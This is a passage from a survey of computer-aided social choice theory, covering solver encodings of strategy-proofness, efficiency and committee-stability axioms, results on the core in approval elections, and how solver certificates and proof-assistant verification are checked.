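| Veto | 0, 1/21, 1/12, 1/2 | Random duple | 2/9 | Uniform veto |

*Uniform plurality* draws the winner at random from the alternatives with the most first places, and *uniform veto* draws it from those with the fewest last places. Given only the constraints, the solver returned all four of these familiar rules, and Mennle and Seuken then proved by hand that they are optimal.

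For plurality, the deficit of random dictatorship is largest when two voters share a favourite. That favourite has a value of 2/3, while the lottery has an expected value of (2/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(1/3) = 5/9. Uniform plurality is most manipulable when the three favourites differ. A voter with the ranking ABC can then make B certain to win by voting for B, which reduces C's probability of winning from 1/3 to 0. The frontier is a straight line between these two rules, so the lowest possible deficit is (1 − 3ε)/9.

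For veto scoring, the frontier has two more corners, and the best rules there are not mixtures of random duple and uniform veto. Mennle and Seuken give these rules only as tables of numbers, which are hard to interpret. Uniform veto is most manipulable when all three voters rank C last, because a voter with the ranking ABC can then raise A's probability from 1/2 to 1 by reporting ACB.

If the rule must also elect any alternative that everyone ranks first, the lowest deficit of a strategy-proof rule for veto scoring doubles to 4/9. By Gibbard's theorem, the only strategy-proof rules that meet this condition are mixtures of dictatorships, and random dictatorship is the best of them. With the ballots ABC, ABC and CBA, random dictatorship never elects B, although B wins under veto scoring because nobody ranks it last.

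Mennle and Seuken also computed the frontiers for 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 voters. Eighteen voters and three alternatives give about 10^14 profiles. Averaging can always make the best rule anonymous and neutral, so profiles that differ only in the names of voters and alternatives can share variables. This leaves 5,638 profiles to consider. As the number of voters grows, the frontiers for both goals seem to approach an L-shape. If this continues, large electorates could have rules that are almost strategy-proof and almost reach the goal, but this is a conjecture.

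### Why efficiency is not a linear constraint

So far, Pareto efficiency has only excluded single alternatives, by setting variables to 0. But a lottery can be a bad choice even if nothing is wrong with any of the alternatives it might elect. Suppose four voters, who may be indifferent, cast these ballots:

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (AC)(BD) | (BD)(AC) | (AD)BC | (BC)AD |

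A coin toss between A and B is better than one between C and D. Both give every voter one of their favourites with probability one half. But when voters 3 and 4 don't get a favourite, they get their last choice under the toss between C and D, and something better under the toss between A and B. Voters 1 and 2 are indifferent between the two tosses.

Stochastic dominance compares lotteries using only the voters' rankings, not their utilities. One lottery *stochastically dominates* another for a voter if, for every alternative a, it is at least as likely to elect something the voter likes at least as much as a, and for some a it is more likely to. It then gives the voter a higher expected utility under every utility function that fits the ranking. Often neither lottery dominates. For example, a voter with the ranking ABC might prefer either B for certain or a lottery that elects A with probability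 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, depending on the voter's utilities.

A lottery is *efficient* if no other lottery dominates it for some voter while being at least as good for everyone else under every fitting utility function. In the example, electing C for certain is efficient because C is the only alternative that voters 1 and 4 both rank first. Electing D for certain is also efficient because D is the only alternative that voters 2 and 3 both rank first. But the coin toss between C and D, which is the average of these two lotteries, is not efficient. If two lotteries satisfy a linear constraint, their average does too, so no set of linear constraints can allow exactly the efficient lotteries.

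We can still state the condition with the word "or". If a lottery gives both C and D a positive probability, shifting a little from each to A and B improves it. The constraint is therefore

x[P,C] = 0 or x[P,D] = 0.

In general, whether a lottery is efficient depends only on which alternatives have positive probability. Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt, Manuel Eberl and Christian Geist use this fact in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*. For each profile, they use small linear programs to find the smallest sets of alternatives that cannot all have positive probability. For each such set, they add one constraint requiring at least one member to have probability 0.

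### A weaker form of strategy-proofness

Brandl and colleagues also weaken strategy-proofness. Gibbard's version rules out any lie that helps the voter under at least one utility function consistent with the voter's preferences. The weaker version rules out only lies that help under every such function, which means that the lottery after the lie stochastically dominates the lottery from an honest vote.

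With strict rankings, one rule that meets only the weaker condition elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives every alternative the same chance. With the ballots ACB, BCA and CAB, C is the Condorcet winner. If voter 1 reports ABC instead, the ballots form Condorcet's profile, so each alternative has probability 1/3. Voter 1 gains if they care mostly about A, but risks getting B, their last choice. No lie under this rule produces a lottery that dominates the truthful one, because a true ballot already supports each alternative against everything the voter likes less.

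In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer uses an intermediate condition that considers only voters whose utility functions belong to a set fixed in advance.

The weaker condition is not linear either. In the encoding by Brandl and colleagues, at least one of the following must hold for every lie:

- For some alternative a, the lie makes it less likely that the rule elects a or something the voter likes at least as much.
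- For every alternative a, this probability stays the same.

Averaging two rules that satisfy this condition can produce a rule that violates it. Suppose a voter has the ranking ABC. Under one rule, a lie raises the probability of A by 0.4 but lowers the probability of getting A or B by 0.1. Under another rule, the same lie lowers the probability of A by 0.1 but raises the probability of getting A or B by 0.4. The lie succeeds under neither rule. If a coin toss decides between the rules, the lie raises both probabilities by 0.15, so it succeeds.

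An SMT solver can handle both axioms, with the probabilities as ordinary real-valued variables.

### Four voters and four alternatives

Brandl and colleagues showed that if voters may be indifferent between alternatives, no lottery rule for at least four voters and four alternatives is anonymous, neutral, efficient and strategy-proof in the weaker sense. This proves a conjecture by Haris Aziz, Felix Brandt and Markus Brill under the additional assumption of neutrality.

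The base case has four voters and four alternatives. A smaller one would not work because *random serial dictatorship* (serial dictatorship with the voters in random order) satisfies all four axioms for up to three alternatives, and also for three voters and up to five alternatives.

Four alternatives have 75 rankings if ties are allowed, so four voters can form 75^4 = 31,640,625 profiles. Combining those that differ only in the names of voters and alternatives leaves 60,865, still too many for the solver. Brandl and colleagues therefore started from the profile in the table above and added only profiles reachable by a few small changes to the ballots. Making or breaking a tie between two alternatives counts as a change of size 1, and swapping them counts as a change of size 2.

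At the starting profile, the axioms allow only one lottery, which gives A and B probability 1/2 each. If we swap A with B and C with D, voters 1 and 2 trade ballots, and so do voters 3 and 4. Anonymity and neutrality then require A and B to have the same probability, and likewise C and D. Efficiency requires C or D to have probability 0, and since their probabilities are equal, both are 0.

From there, the search first allowed three changes in a row, of sizes up to 1, 2 and 2, and the axioms were still compatible. With four changes, of sizes up to 1, 2, 1 and 2, the solver MathSAT found the constraints unsatisfiable in less than three minutes. This search only used lies of size 1 or 2, so the theorem holds even if voters never tell bigger lies.

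Brandl and colleagues then extracted a minimal unsatisfiable set of 94 constraints on 47 profiles, not counting those that make the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is tedious to check when written out by hand, but the proof assistant Isabelle has verified it. None of the 15 weaker theorems they list for comparison needs more than 13 profiles. They doubt that anyone would have found the proof without a computer.

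The step to larger cases is short because voters may be indifferent. A suitable rule for more voters and alternatives would give one for four of each:

- Add the missing alternatives at the bottom of each of the four ballots, tied with one another.
- Add the missing voters, and let them be indifferent between all alternatives.

The four original voters all prefer the original alternatives to the added ones, and the other voters are indifferent. Efficiency therefore gives the added alternatives probability 0, so the larger rule's lottery is also a lottery over the four original alternatives. The other axioms carry over too.

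### Which axiom gives way

With strict rankings, random dictatorship satisfies all four axioms. It is efficient because any lottery that is at least as good for everyone must give each voter's favourite at least the probability it has under random dictatorship. These probabilities already add up to 1, so the two lotteries must be the same.

When ballots allow ties, a voter can have several favourites, and the rule needs some way to choose between them. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that every extension of random dictatorship to such ballots violates at least one of the four axioms. This result follows directly from the later theorem, but the 2015 proof needs only 13 profiles.

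Random serial dictatorship is the best-known extension, and it gives up efficiency. At the starting profile, each voter has the first turn with probability 1/4:

| First voter | What remains | Result of the later turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C | A with probability 1/2, C with 1/2 |
| 2 | B, D | B with probability 1/2, D with 1/2 |
| 3 | A, D | A with probability 2/3, D with 1/3 |
| 4 | B, C | B with probability 2/3, C with 1/3 |

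Overall, A and B each have probability 7/24, and C and D each have 5/24. Since C and D both have positive probability, the lottery is inefficient, and the coin toss between A and B dominates it for voters 3 and 4. Every order of the voters leads to an alternative that is Pareto efficient by itself, so the inefficiency comes from the averaging that makes the rule anonymous.

Other rules give up a different axiom. A serial dictatorship with a fixed order is efficient, neutral and strategy-proof, but not anonymous. *Maximal lotteries* are anonymous, neutral and efficient, but voters can manipulate them. They come from a game like the one that defines the bipartisan set, except that the payoffs depend on the sizes of the majorities. Brandl and colleagues left open whether a rule can be anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof without being neutral. Their proof uses only part of the neutrality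 axiom.

The impossibility remains if voters report utilities instead of rankings. Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that only dictatorships are then both strategy-proof and efficient for the reported utilities. Brandl and colleagues explain that, for anonymous and neutral rules, his impossibility follows from the new theorem. One can fix a utility function for each ranking and apply the rule to these utilities, which gives a lottery rule of the kind the theorem excludes.

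Ties arise when the alternatives are ways of assigning objects to people. Three objects can be assigned to three people in six ways, and a person who cares only about their own object is indifferent between the two assignments that give them the same one. Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin showed in 2001 that no random assignment rule is efficient, strategy-proof in Gibbard's sense and fair to people with identical preferences. They also showed that a rule can meet the other two conditions and the weaker form of strategy-proofness if people rank the objects strictly. Akshay-Kumar Katta and Jay Sethuraman proved in 2006 that if people may be indifferent between objects, no rule can combine even the weaker form with efficiency and a stronger kind of fairness, under which nobody would rather have someone else's chances. The theorem on voting does not settle such cases, because it allows ballots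 that no assignment problem produces.

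## Searching over electorates instead of rules

Axioms like strategy-proofness connect different profiles, so a search for a rule needs a whole table. Other requirements concern one profile at a time, for example that no alternative beat the winner by majority. A rule that always meets such a requirement exists exactly when every profile has an outcome that meets it. Researchers can therefore search for a single profile in which every possible outcome fails, instead of searching for a rule. Condorcet's profile is one such counterexample for the majority requirement.

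### Shares of voters as variables

Whether a majority prefers A to B depends only on the share of voters who have each ranking. A program can therefore use one variable x[s] for the share of each ranking s. The shares are at least 0 and add up to 1. In Condorcet's profile, x[ABC], x[BCA] and x[CAB] are each one third.

With three alternatives, six such variables cover electorates of every size, so the results need no induction on the number of voters. By comparison, 12 voters alone can form more than two billion profiles. Any solution with rational shares describes an actual electorate. For instance, shares of 7/12 and 5/12 fit 12 voters. The programs below always have a rational optimal solution because all their coefficients are rational.

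### A program for stable committees

*MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026) applies this idea to committees of k members when voters rank m alternatives. A *challenger* is an alternative outside the committee, and its *support* is the share of voters who prefer it to every member. A committee is *α-undominated* if every challenger has support below α. When α is 1/2, such a committee is called a *Condorcet winning set*. In Condorcet's profile, no single alternative forms a Condorcet winning set, but any two do, because the third has support of only 1/3.

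For any k, there are elections in which every k-member committee faces a challenger with support arbitrarily close to 2/(k + 1). The conjecture is that every election has a 2/(k + 1)-undominated committee. The best general bound is much weaker, at about 4.91/k, according to *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs* (2026). For small committees, *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (2026) explains a better bound by Song, Nguyen and Lin, which is 0.465 for five members. Every election therefore has a Condorcet winning set of at most five. Whether three or four members always suffice is open.

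The program of Zilberstein and colleagues looks for the worst electorate. Besides the shares x[s], it has a variable α and a 0–1 variable y[W,c] for each committee W and challenger c. It maximises α under these constraints:

- The shares x[s] add up to 1.
- For each W, the variables y[W,c] add up to 1 over all challengers c.
- For each W and c, the support of c against W, plus 1 − y[W,c], is at least α.

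The support is linear because it is the sum of x[s] over the rankings that put c above every member of W. The 0–1 variables express an "or", because at least one challenger to each committee must have support of α or more.

The program is exact. For a fixed electorate, the solver sets y[W,c] = 1 for exactly one challenger c to each committee W, and α cannot exceed that challenger's support. The constraints for the other challengers always hold because their left sides are at least 1. α is highest when the solver selects the strongest challenger to every committee, so its maximum is the support of the strongest challenger to the most stable committee. Maximising over all electorates gives the worst case, α*. Every electorate has an α-undominated committee exactly when α is greater than α*.

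The number of rankings grows as m!, so Zilberstein and colleagues shrink the program in three ways:

- The order of the last k places on a ballot does not matter. A challenger in one of these places leaves only k − 1 of them for the committee, so some member ranks higher. A challenger further up beats everything in these places, whatever their order. With eight alternatives and three seats, this reduces 40,320 rankings to 6,720.
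- The names of the alternatives do not matter either. The program can fix the first k alternatives as the most stable committee and the next one as its strongest challenger.
- An alternative version replaces the rankings with the share of voters who like c best among the alternatives in A, for every set A and every c in it. Nine alternatives then need 2,304 variables instead of 362,880. Additional inequalities ensure that the shares come from actual rankings. This version saves memory but was slower on small cases.

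### Up to eight alternatives

The table gives α* for committees of two to five members. Where it shows a range, the solver stopped after 81,400 seconds, almost 23 hours. By then it had found an electorate that reaches the lower number and had ruled out any value above the higher one.

| Committee size | m = 5 | m = 6 | m = 7 | m = 8 | 2/(k + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 0.467 | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.532–0.600 | 0.667 |
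| k = 3 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.353–0.400 | 0.375–0.444 | 0.500 |
| k = 4 | 0.200 | 0.231 | 0.250 | 0.275–0.333 | 0.400 |
| k = 5 | – | 0.167 | 0.190 | 0.203–0.250 | 0.333 |

Every number, including the upper end of each range, is below the conjectured bound in the last column, so the conjecture holds for up to eight alternatives, even where the solver did not find the exact optimum. The row for k = 3 also shows that three members are always enough for a Condorcet winning set when there are at most eight alternatives. Two members are sometimes too few, because with six alternatives there are electorates in which every pair faces a challenger whom half of the voters prefer to both.

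The values stay well below the conjectured bound because the worst known elections have many alternatives. To approximate those elections, Zilberstein and colleagues let each alternative in the program stand for an endless block of *clones*. All voters rank a block's clones next to one another and in the same cyclic order, but different voters start the cycle at different points.

Suppose that blocks A, B and C form Condorcet's profile and the committee has two members. If both come from A, any clone from C has support 2/3. If one comes from A and one from B, the A clone just before the chosen one in the cycle has support close to 2/3, because almost all voters prefer it to the chosen A clone and 2/3 of voters rank block A above block B. The value 2/3 is 2/(k + 1) for k = 2. The program found nothing worse than the conjectured bound for up to five blocks, or for six blocks and up to three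 seats.

### Committees that include most alternatives

Zilberstein and colleagues also prove the conjecture by hand whenever k is at least 8m/9. Their proof covers, for example, 18 alternatives and 15 seats, where the conjectured bound is 2/16 = 1/8.

If 11 of the 18 alternatives are drawn at random, each of the seven outsiders has a 1/12 chance of being ranked above all 11 by any given voter, because the outsider and the 11 drawn are equally likely to be the highest. The total support of the seven outsiders therefore averages 7/12, so some choice of 11 gives a total of at most 7/12. Adding the four outsiders with the most support to that choice completes the committee. Each remaining outsider had no more support than any of these four, so five times its support is at most 7/12. Its support was therefore at most 7/60, which is less than 1/8, and enlarging the committee cannot have increased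 it.

Starting with t alternatives instead of 11 gives the general bound

α* ≤ (m − t) / ((t + 1)(k − t + 1)).

When t is about three quarters of k, this bound is below 2/(k + 1) if k + 1 is at least 8m/9. The bound is weaker for smaller committees, but it still improves on 4.91/k if k + 1 is at least 0.563m.

### Stable but not proportional

The same variables can express other properties of committees. Zilberstein and colleagues use them to find the smallest cases in which stability, meaning that a committee is 2/(k + 1)-undominated, differs from proportional representation.

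One of their proportionality axioms is *Rank-PJR+*. Suppose that a group makes up at least ℓ/k of the voters, and all of them rank the same outsider among their top r alternatives. The top r places on the group's ballots must then contain at least ℓ different committee members. Two small elections separate this axiom from stability:

- All voters report ACB, and the committee is {A, B}. It is stable, because nobody prefers C to A. But everyone ranks C among their top two, and the only member in those places is A, although the whole electorate is entitled to two.
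- Half of the voters report BAC, the other half report CBA, and A wins the only seat. This is not stable, because everyone prefers B to A. It satisfies Rank-PJR+, because only the whole electorate is entitled to a member, and half of the voters rank A as high as second.

*Rank-EJR+* is stronger and requires at least one voter in the group to have ℓ committee members among their top r. The same two elections separate it from stability.

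Under *rank-priceability*, all voters have equal budgets and use them to buy the committee members at a common price. For any outsider and any r, consider the voters who rank that outsider among their top r, and count only what they spend on members they also rank in their top r. The rest of their money must not exceed the price. Suppose that seven voters report CBA, five report BCA, and the committee is {A, B}. The committee is stable, since C's support of 7/12 is less than 2/3. With two members to buy, the price can be at most half of all the money. But the voters who rank C first hold 7/12 of the money, and for r = 1 none of it counts as spent, so the committee is not rank-priceable.

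| Axiom | Smallest stable committee that violates it | Smallest unstable committee that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-PJR+ | m = 3, k = 2 | m = 3, k = 1 |
| Rank-EJR+ | m = 3, k = 2 | m = 3, k = 1 |
| Rank-priceability | m = 3, k = 2 | m = 2, k = 1 |

These examples concern particular committees, and another committee in the same election may have both properties. For Rank-PJR+ and up to six alternatives, the solver showed that such a committee always exists. Requiring the axiom did not change the worst-case values of α.

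### The core in approval elections

The approach comes from an earlier program by Berker and colleagues for voters who approve candidates instead of ranking them. A group of voters can *block* a committee of k members by proposing a set T of candidates if each of them approves more candidates in T than in the committee, and they make up at least |T|/k of the electorate, where |T| is the size of T. A committee that no group can block is in the *core*. Their example has three seats and six voters:

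| Voters | Approved candidates |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 and 3 | B, D |
| 4 and 5 | B, E |
| 6 | D, E |

The committee {A, C, E} is not in the core. Voters 2 to 5 make up two thirds of the electorate, so they can claim two of the three seats, and each of them approves more candidates in {B, E} than in the committee. The committee {B, D, E} is in the core.

Whether the core can ever be empty had been open for about a decade. The program has a variable for the share of voters who cast each possible ballot, and a 0–1 variable for each pair of a committee and a proposal. The *excess* of a proposal T is the share of voters who prefer it to the committee, minus |T|/k. The solver searches for the electorate that maximises the excess of the best proposal against the most stable committee. If this maximum is negative, no electorate of any size has an empty core.

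The result was negative for every committee size with up to seven candidates. The case with seven candidates and three seats needs 2,205 binary variables and took up to two and a half hours on a laptop. The case that timed out, with eight candidates and four seats, needs 11,340.

The optimal value was always −1/(k(k + 1)), regardless of the number of candidates. This equals 1/(k + 1) − 1/k, which arises when voters split equally among k + 1 candidates and each approves only one. At least one of these candidates then misses out, and their supporters make up 1/(k + 1) of the electorate but would need 1/k to block. This pattern led Berker and colleagues to the *Droop core*, which lets a group block if it makes up more than |T|/(k + 1) of the electorate. The Droop core was also never empty for the same sizes. They used linear programming duality to prove this for any number of candidates when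 only one of them misses out.

At the same time, *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (Peters, 2025) proved by other means that, with up to eight seats, the core is never empty and proportional approval voting can always find a committee in it. This already covered all the sizes that the program had settled for the ordinary core.

### The general proof

*Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) then proved that the core is never empty. Four months earlier, *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types*, by the same authors, had proved this only for electorates with at most seven different ballots.

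The general proof gives each of the n voters a budget of 1. Voters pay committee members they approve and keep the rest as a reserve, under three conditions:

1. A voter's reserve is at least as large as each of their payments.
2. No member receives more than n/k.
3. The supporters of any losing candidate have less than n/k in reserve altogether.

A committee with such payments is in the core. Suppose each voter in a group approves more candidates in T than in the committee. Let each of them keep their payments to committee members who are also in T, and pay their full reserve to each newcomer they approve, meaning each approved candidate in T who is not on the committee. Each voter approves more newcomers than committee members left out of T, so each pays at least 1 in total. No candidate in T receives more than n/k, and newcomers receive less, so the group has fewer than |T| × n/k voters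 and cannot block the committee.

In the example, {B, D, E} passes this test if each voter splits their budget equally among their approved members and their reserve. B receives 1/2 + 4 × 1/3 = 11/6, D and E receive 1 each, and the limit is 6/3 = 2. The losers A and C have a single supporter, whose reserve is 1/2.

Proportional approval voting satisfies the first and third conditions with equal splits, but some members may receive too much. Becker and colleagues therefore choose the committee and the payments together, using a score that rewards even splits and enforces the first two conditions. If a losing candidate's supporters had n/k in reserve, adding that candidate would raise the score by at least n/k. Removing some member would then lower it by at most n/(k + 1), so the swap would raise the score overall. The highest-scoring committee must then also satisfy the third condition.

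Becker and colleagues extend the theorem to the Droop core, which explains the pattern in the earlier computation. If at most |T|/(k + 1) of the voters support each proposal T, then the excess of T is at most |T|/(k + 1) − |T|/k, which is never greater than −1/(k(k + 1)). The optimal value is therefore −1/(k(k + 1)) for all m and k.

The theorem makes the search for an empty core unnecessary, but Berker and colleagues also used their program to compare the core with other axioms, and those results still stand. *Weak priceability* requires a price for each voter and candidate such that no candidate's prices add up to more than n/k. Each voter has a budget of 1, which must be too small to buy the committee members they approve plus one more candidate they approve. In the example, the committee {A, B, C} is in the core but violates this axiom. The prices of B and D would have to add up to more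 than 1 for voter 2 and again for voter 3, as would the prices of B and E for voter 4 and again for voter 5. For voter 6, D and E would each have to cost more than 1. These prices would total more than 6, but the prices of B, D and E can total at most 6, since each candidate's limit is 2. A similar counterexample with four candidates and two seats refuted a published conjecture that the core is equivalent to *Lindahl priceability*, a stronger axiom of this kind.

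### Solver certificates and AI proofs

Zilberstein and colleagues compare the certificates of their programs with proofs found with generative AI. The core is a good test case because researchers have tried both methods on it. Becker and colleagues used OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which found their voting rule and existence proof in a long interactive session. They first asked only for an approximate result, then repeatedly prompted the model for improvements, which led it to the new score. They also suggested aiming for a property stronger than the core. They then checked the proof and rewrote it for human readers.

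The earlier computation is less certain than the existence theorem for the ordinary core. The proof assistant Lean has verified the theorem for any number of voters, candidates and seats, whereas the computation covers seven candidates and relies on the solver Gurobi having excluded every worse electorate, up to a numerical tolerance.

The solver can either prove or refute a claim, whereas an AI model that fails to find a proof leaves the question open. If some electorate with seven candidates had an empty core, the program would have returned it, and anyone could have confirmed it by counting votes. The program also returns the worst electorate and, for comparisons between axioms, the smallest counterexample.

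*Jointly Satisfying Pareto Optimality and Justified Representation is NP-Hard* (Dong, 2026) proves that finding a committee that is Pareto efficient and satisfies *justified representation*, which only rules out blocking proposals with a single candidate, is NP-hard. ChatGPT Astra found the first proof, and Dong verified and rewrote it. The theorem is about how computing time grows with the size of the election, so no search at a fixed size could have established it. The best committees under the rule of Becker and colleagues have both properties, so finding one of them is also NP-hard, although a local search finds some committee in the core in polynomial time.

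## Checking the encodings and the proofs

When a solver finds a voting rule, anyone can check the rule's table. The answer "infeasible" comes without such a table, and it can be wrong for three reasons. The solver can have a bug. The program that writes the constraints can also have a bug, such as confusing true and false ballots. Finally, a program that does exactly what its author intended can still encode something other than the axiom. For example, Konczak's program lists some alternatives as possible winners although they cannot win.

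| Possible error | Remedies |
|---|---|
| The solver makes a mistake | A second solver, or a certificate that a simple program can check |
| The program writes the wrong constraints | Published code, tests on known rules, a contradiction small enough to read |
| The constraints do not express the axiom | A formal proof that derives them from the axiom's definition |

### Refutations from SAT solvers

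Many SAT solvers can output a *refutation* of an unsatisfiable formula. This is a list of new clauses, each following from the formula and the earlier clauses in the list. The last is the empty clause, which has no literals and so cannot be true.

To check a new clause, a program supposes that all its parts are false. It then looks for clauses with only one part that can still be true, makes that part true, and continues until some clause has no part left that can be true. For example, a refutation of the four clauses "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q" and "not p or not q" consists of the clause "p" and the empty clause. If p were false, the first two clauses would require q to be both true and false, so "p" follows. Once p is true, the last two clauses require the same, so the empty clause follows.

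The checker never has to search, so it can be much simpler than the solver. However, refutations can be enormous, and Geist and Peters mention two from other areas of mathematics that take up 13 gigabytes and 200 terabytes. Running several solvers is an easier but weaker check. In *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, Brandl and colleagues used four solvers to confirm that the 94 constraints for their theorem on lottery rules cannot all be satisfied.

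### Rounding errors and Farkas' lemma

Most linear programming solvers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and accept solutions that violate a constraint slightly. Both can lead to wrong answers. The inequalities x ≤ 1/3 and 3x ≥ 1 have one solution, x = 1/3. Rounding 1/3 to 0.3333 in the first inequality leaves them with no solution. But a solver that tolerates violations of up to 10^-4 still accepts x = 1/3 and reports that the rounded inequalities are feasible.

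Exact arithmetic avoids this problem. Multiplying x ≤ 0.3333 by 3 gives 3x ≤ 0.9999, which contradicts 3x ≥ 1. By *Farkas' lemma*, every infeasible set of linear inequalities has a proof of this kind. After writing all the inequalities in the same direction, one can multiply them by non-negative numbers and add them so that the variables cancel and a false statement remains, here 1 ≤ 0.9999. The multipliers, here 3 and 1, form a dual certificate. If the coefficients are fractions, the multipliers can be fractions too, so anyone can check the certificate exactly, even if a floating-point solver helped to find it. Endriss's seven constraints for the majority criterion have a certificate in which every multiplier is 1.

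A 0–1 program whose relaxation is feasible has no such certificate, so its infeasibility has to be proved by cases. Suppose x, y and z must each be 0 or 1, no two of them may add up to more than 1, and all three must add up to at least 1.5. If x = 0, then y + z would have to be at least 1.5, which exceeds the limit of 1. If x = 1, then y and z must both be 0, and the total is only 1. Each case has its own certificate, and together they prove that the program has no solution. For larger programs, the cases form a tree with a certificate at the end of every branch, and without this tree one has to trust the solver's arithmetic.

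In *Verifying Randomised Social Choice*, Eberl uses a linear programming solver to find inefficient lotteries. For each one, the solver returns a better lottery, which the proof assistant Isabelle then checks. The solver uses exact fractions because Isabelle would reject a lottery with even a tiny rounding error. If the solver missed an inefficient lottery, the proof would only have fewer constraints.

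### Tests on known rules

A programmer can test an encoding by inserting the table of a known rule and checking which constraints it violates. Suppose the programmer encodes strategy-proofness backwards, forbidding lies that make the voter worse off. Plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking violates both the reversed constraints and the correct ones, so testing it would not reveal the mistake. Testing a dictatorship would, because dictatorships are strategy-proof but violate the reversed constraints. A dictator with the ranking ABC who reports BAC gets B instead of A, which the reversed constraints forbid. The test therefore needs rules that should pass as well as rules that should fail. For impossibility theorems, the rules that should pass matter most, because only constraints that are too strict can create a false contradiction.

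Counting solutions is a more demanding test. For example, Tang and Lin counted 17 monotonic choice rules, which matches Endriss's count of strategy-proof rules, as it should on the full domain.

An encoding should also reproduce known theorems. Brandl and colleagues changed theirs to represent two impossibility theorems on random assignment, one by Bogomolnaia and Moulin and the other by Katta and Sethuraman. The solvers confirmed both theorems, and also confirmed that the axioms for lottery rules are compatible when there are fewer than four alternatives. Lederer published the code that generates his formula for ranking rules, and expects researchers who know the method could verify it in less than a day.

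Eberl tested his formal definitions in a similar way. His Isabelle library, *Randomised Social Choice*, includes proofs about random serial dictatorship and a simple extension of random dictatorship. The extension draws a voter at random and then one of that voter's favourites. As theory predicts, random serial dictatorship never elects a Pareto-dominated alternative, but the extension can. For example, if voter 1 is indifferent between A and B while voter 2 prefers A, the extension elects B with probability 1/4.

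### From a contradiction to a readable proof

The basic way to extract a minimal unsatisfiable set is to remove constraints one at a time and rerun the solver after each removal. If the remaining constraints still contradict each other, the removed constraint stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. One pass through the list is enough, because a constraint needed for the contradiction in a larger set is still needed after others are removed.

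For SAT formulas, Geist and Peters recommend the program MUSer2 to find a minimal unsatisfiable set of clauses. It can also treat all the clauses about one profile as a unit, which often makes the result easier to interpret. Another program, MARCO, lists all the minimal sets, so researchers can look for a simpler one. To turn the set into a proof, Geist and Peters draw a diagram of its profiles, with lines between those that strategy-proofness connects. The proof begins at the profiles where an axiom fixes the winner and works towards the profile where no winner is left.

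Their own example is the theorem that no choice rule for three voters and three alternatives satisfies both strategy-proofness and the majority criterion. The proof supposes in turn that each alternative wins and finds a successful lie:

| Ballots | Supposed winner | Liar's true ranking | False report | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, BCA, CAB | A | BCA | CAB | C, by majority |
| ABC, BCA, CAB | C | ABC | BAC | B, by majority |
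| ABC, BAC, CAB | B | CAB | ABC | A, by majority |
| ABC, BAC, CAB | A or C | BAC | BCA | B, by the first two rows |

The first two rows show that B must win at Condorcet's profile. The last two rows leave no winner at the other profile. Geist and Peters count nine clauses, but the proof needs ten, because the last row takes one clause to exclude A and another to exclude C.

A minimal set is not always the smallest one. If B wins at Condorcet's profile, the voter with the ranking CAB can report ABC and make A win. This leaves no possible winner at Condorcet's profile, so the proof does not need the second profile. The resulting proof is essentially Endriss's seven-clause contradiction.

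### Verification in proof assistants

A proof assistant checks proofs written in a formal language. In Isabelle, the user supplies the main steps and the software fills in the gaps. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step, so a bug elsewhere in the software may make a proof fail but should not make Isabelle accept a false theorem. Holliday, Norman and Pacuit (2021) note that the first work of this kind in social choice checked proofs of Arrow's theorem in Isabelle and another system, Mizar.

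When Eberl began to verify the impossibility for lottery rules, no readable proof existed. From the 47 profiles, Isabelle derived 256 constraints for strategy-proofness and 45 for symmetry and efficiency. With an SMT solver, Isabelle could prove in about eight seconds that these constraints contradict each other, but only as one opaque step.

To break this step up, Eberl guessed facts that would simplify many constraints at once, for example that some alternative has probability 0 at a certain profile. Contradictory constraints imply every statement, so any guess could be proved, but the useful ones followed from only a few constraints. He proved these separately and ran the solver on the smaller problem that remained, repeating this until nothing was left to solve. The finished proof is about 400 lines long and uses 85 of the strategy-proofness constraints. It has no large case distinctions,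 although the constraints contain more than 60 disjunctions.

Eberl also found a mistake in the proof of an earlier theorem that no extension of random dictatorship to ballots with ties satisfies the same four axioms. The case with four voters and four alternatives was correct. To extend it, the proof added voters who are indifferent between all alternatives. But an extension of random dictatorship only has to agree with random dictatorship when every voter has a single favourite, and the added voters have none. The smaller rule that the proof constructs may therefore not extend random dictatorship. A published correction added an assumption, which the later theorem on lottery rules made unnecessary. As with the gap in Peters's theorem on committees, the mistake was in a step that people had considered routine.

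The proof that no ranking rule is anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof needs much larger base cases. In Eberl and Lederer's formal proof, Isabelle derives every clause from the axioms and checks a refutation that a SAT solver produced in advance. The base case with two voters and five alternatives uses 198 profiles. The one with four voters and four alternatives uses 9,900 profiles and 254,269 clauses for strategy-proofness. Isabelle also verified the theorem on majority consistency. People still have to check that the axioms are formally defined as intended.

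Both base cases include an extra assumption that shortens the search. With two voters, the formula assumes that the rule returns ABCDE when the ballots are ABCDE and ACBED. The Isabelle proof justifies this too. Since the voters disagree only about B and C and about D and E, unanimity leaves four possible outputs. If the output is one of the two ballots, we can rename the alternatives so that it is ABCDE. Suppose instead that it is ACBDE:

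| Ballots | Output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ABCDE, ACBED | ACBDE | Supposed |
| ACBDE, ACBED | ACBDE | Otherwise the first voter would report ABCDE |
| ABCDE, ACBDE | ACBDE | Otherwise the second voter would report ACBED |
| ABCED, ACBDE | One of the two ballots | Explained below |

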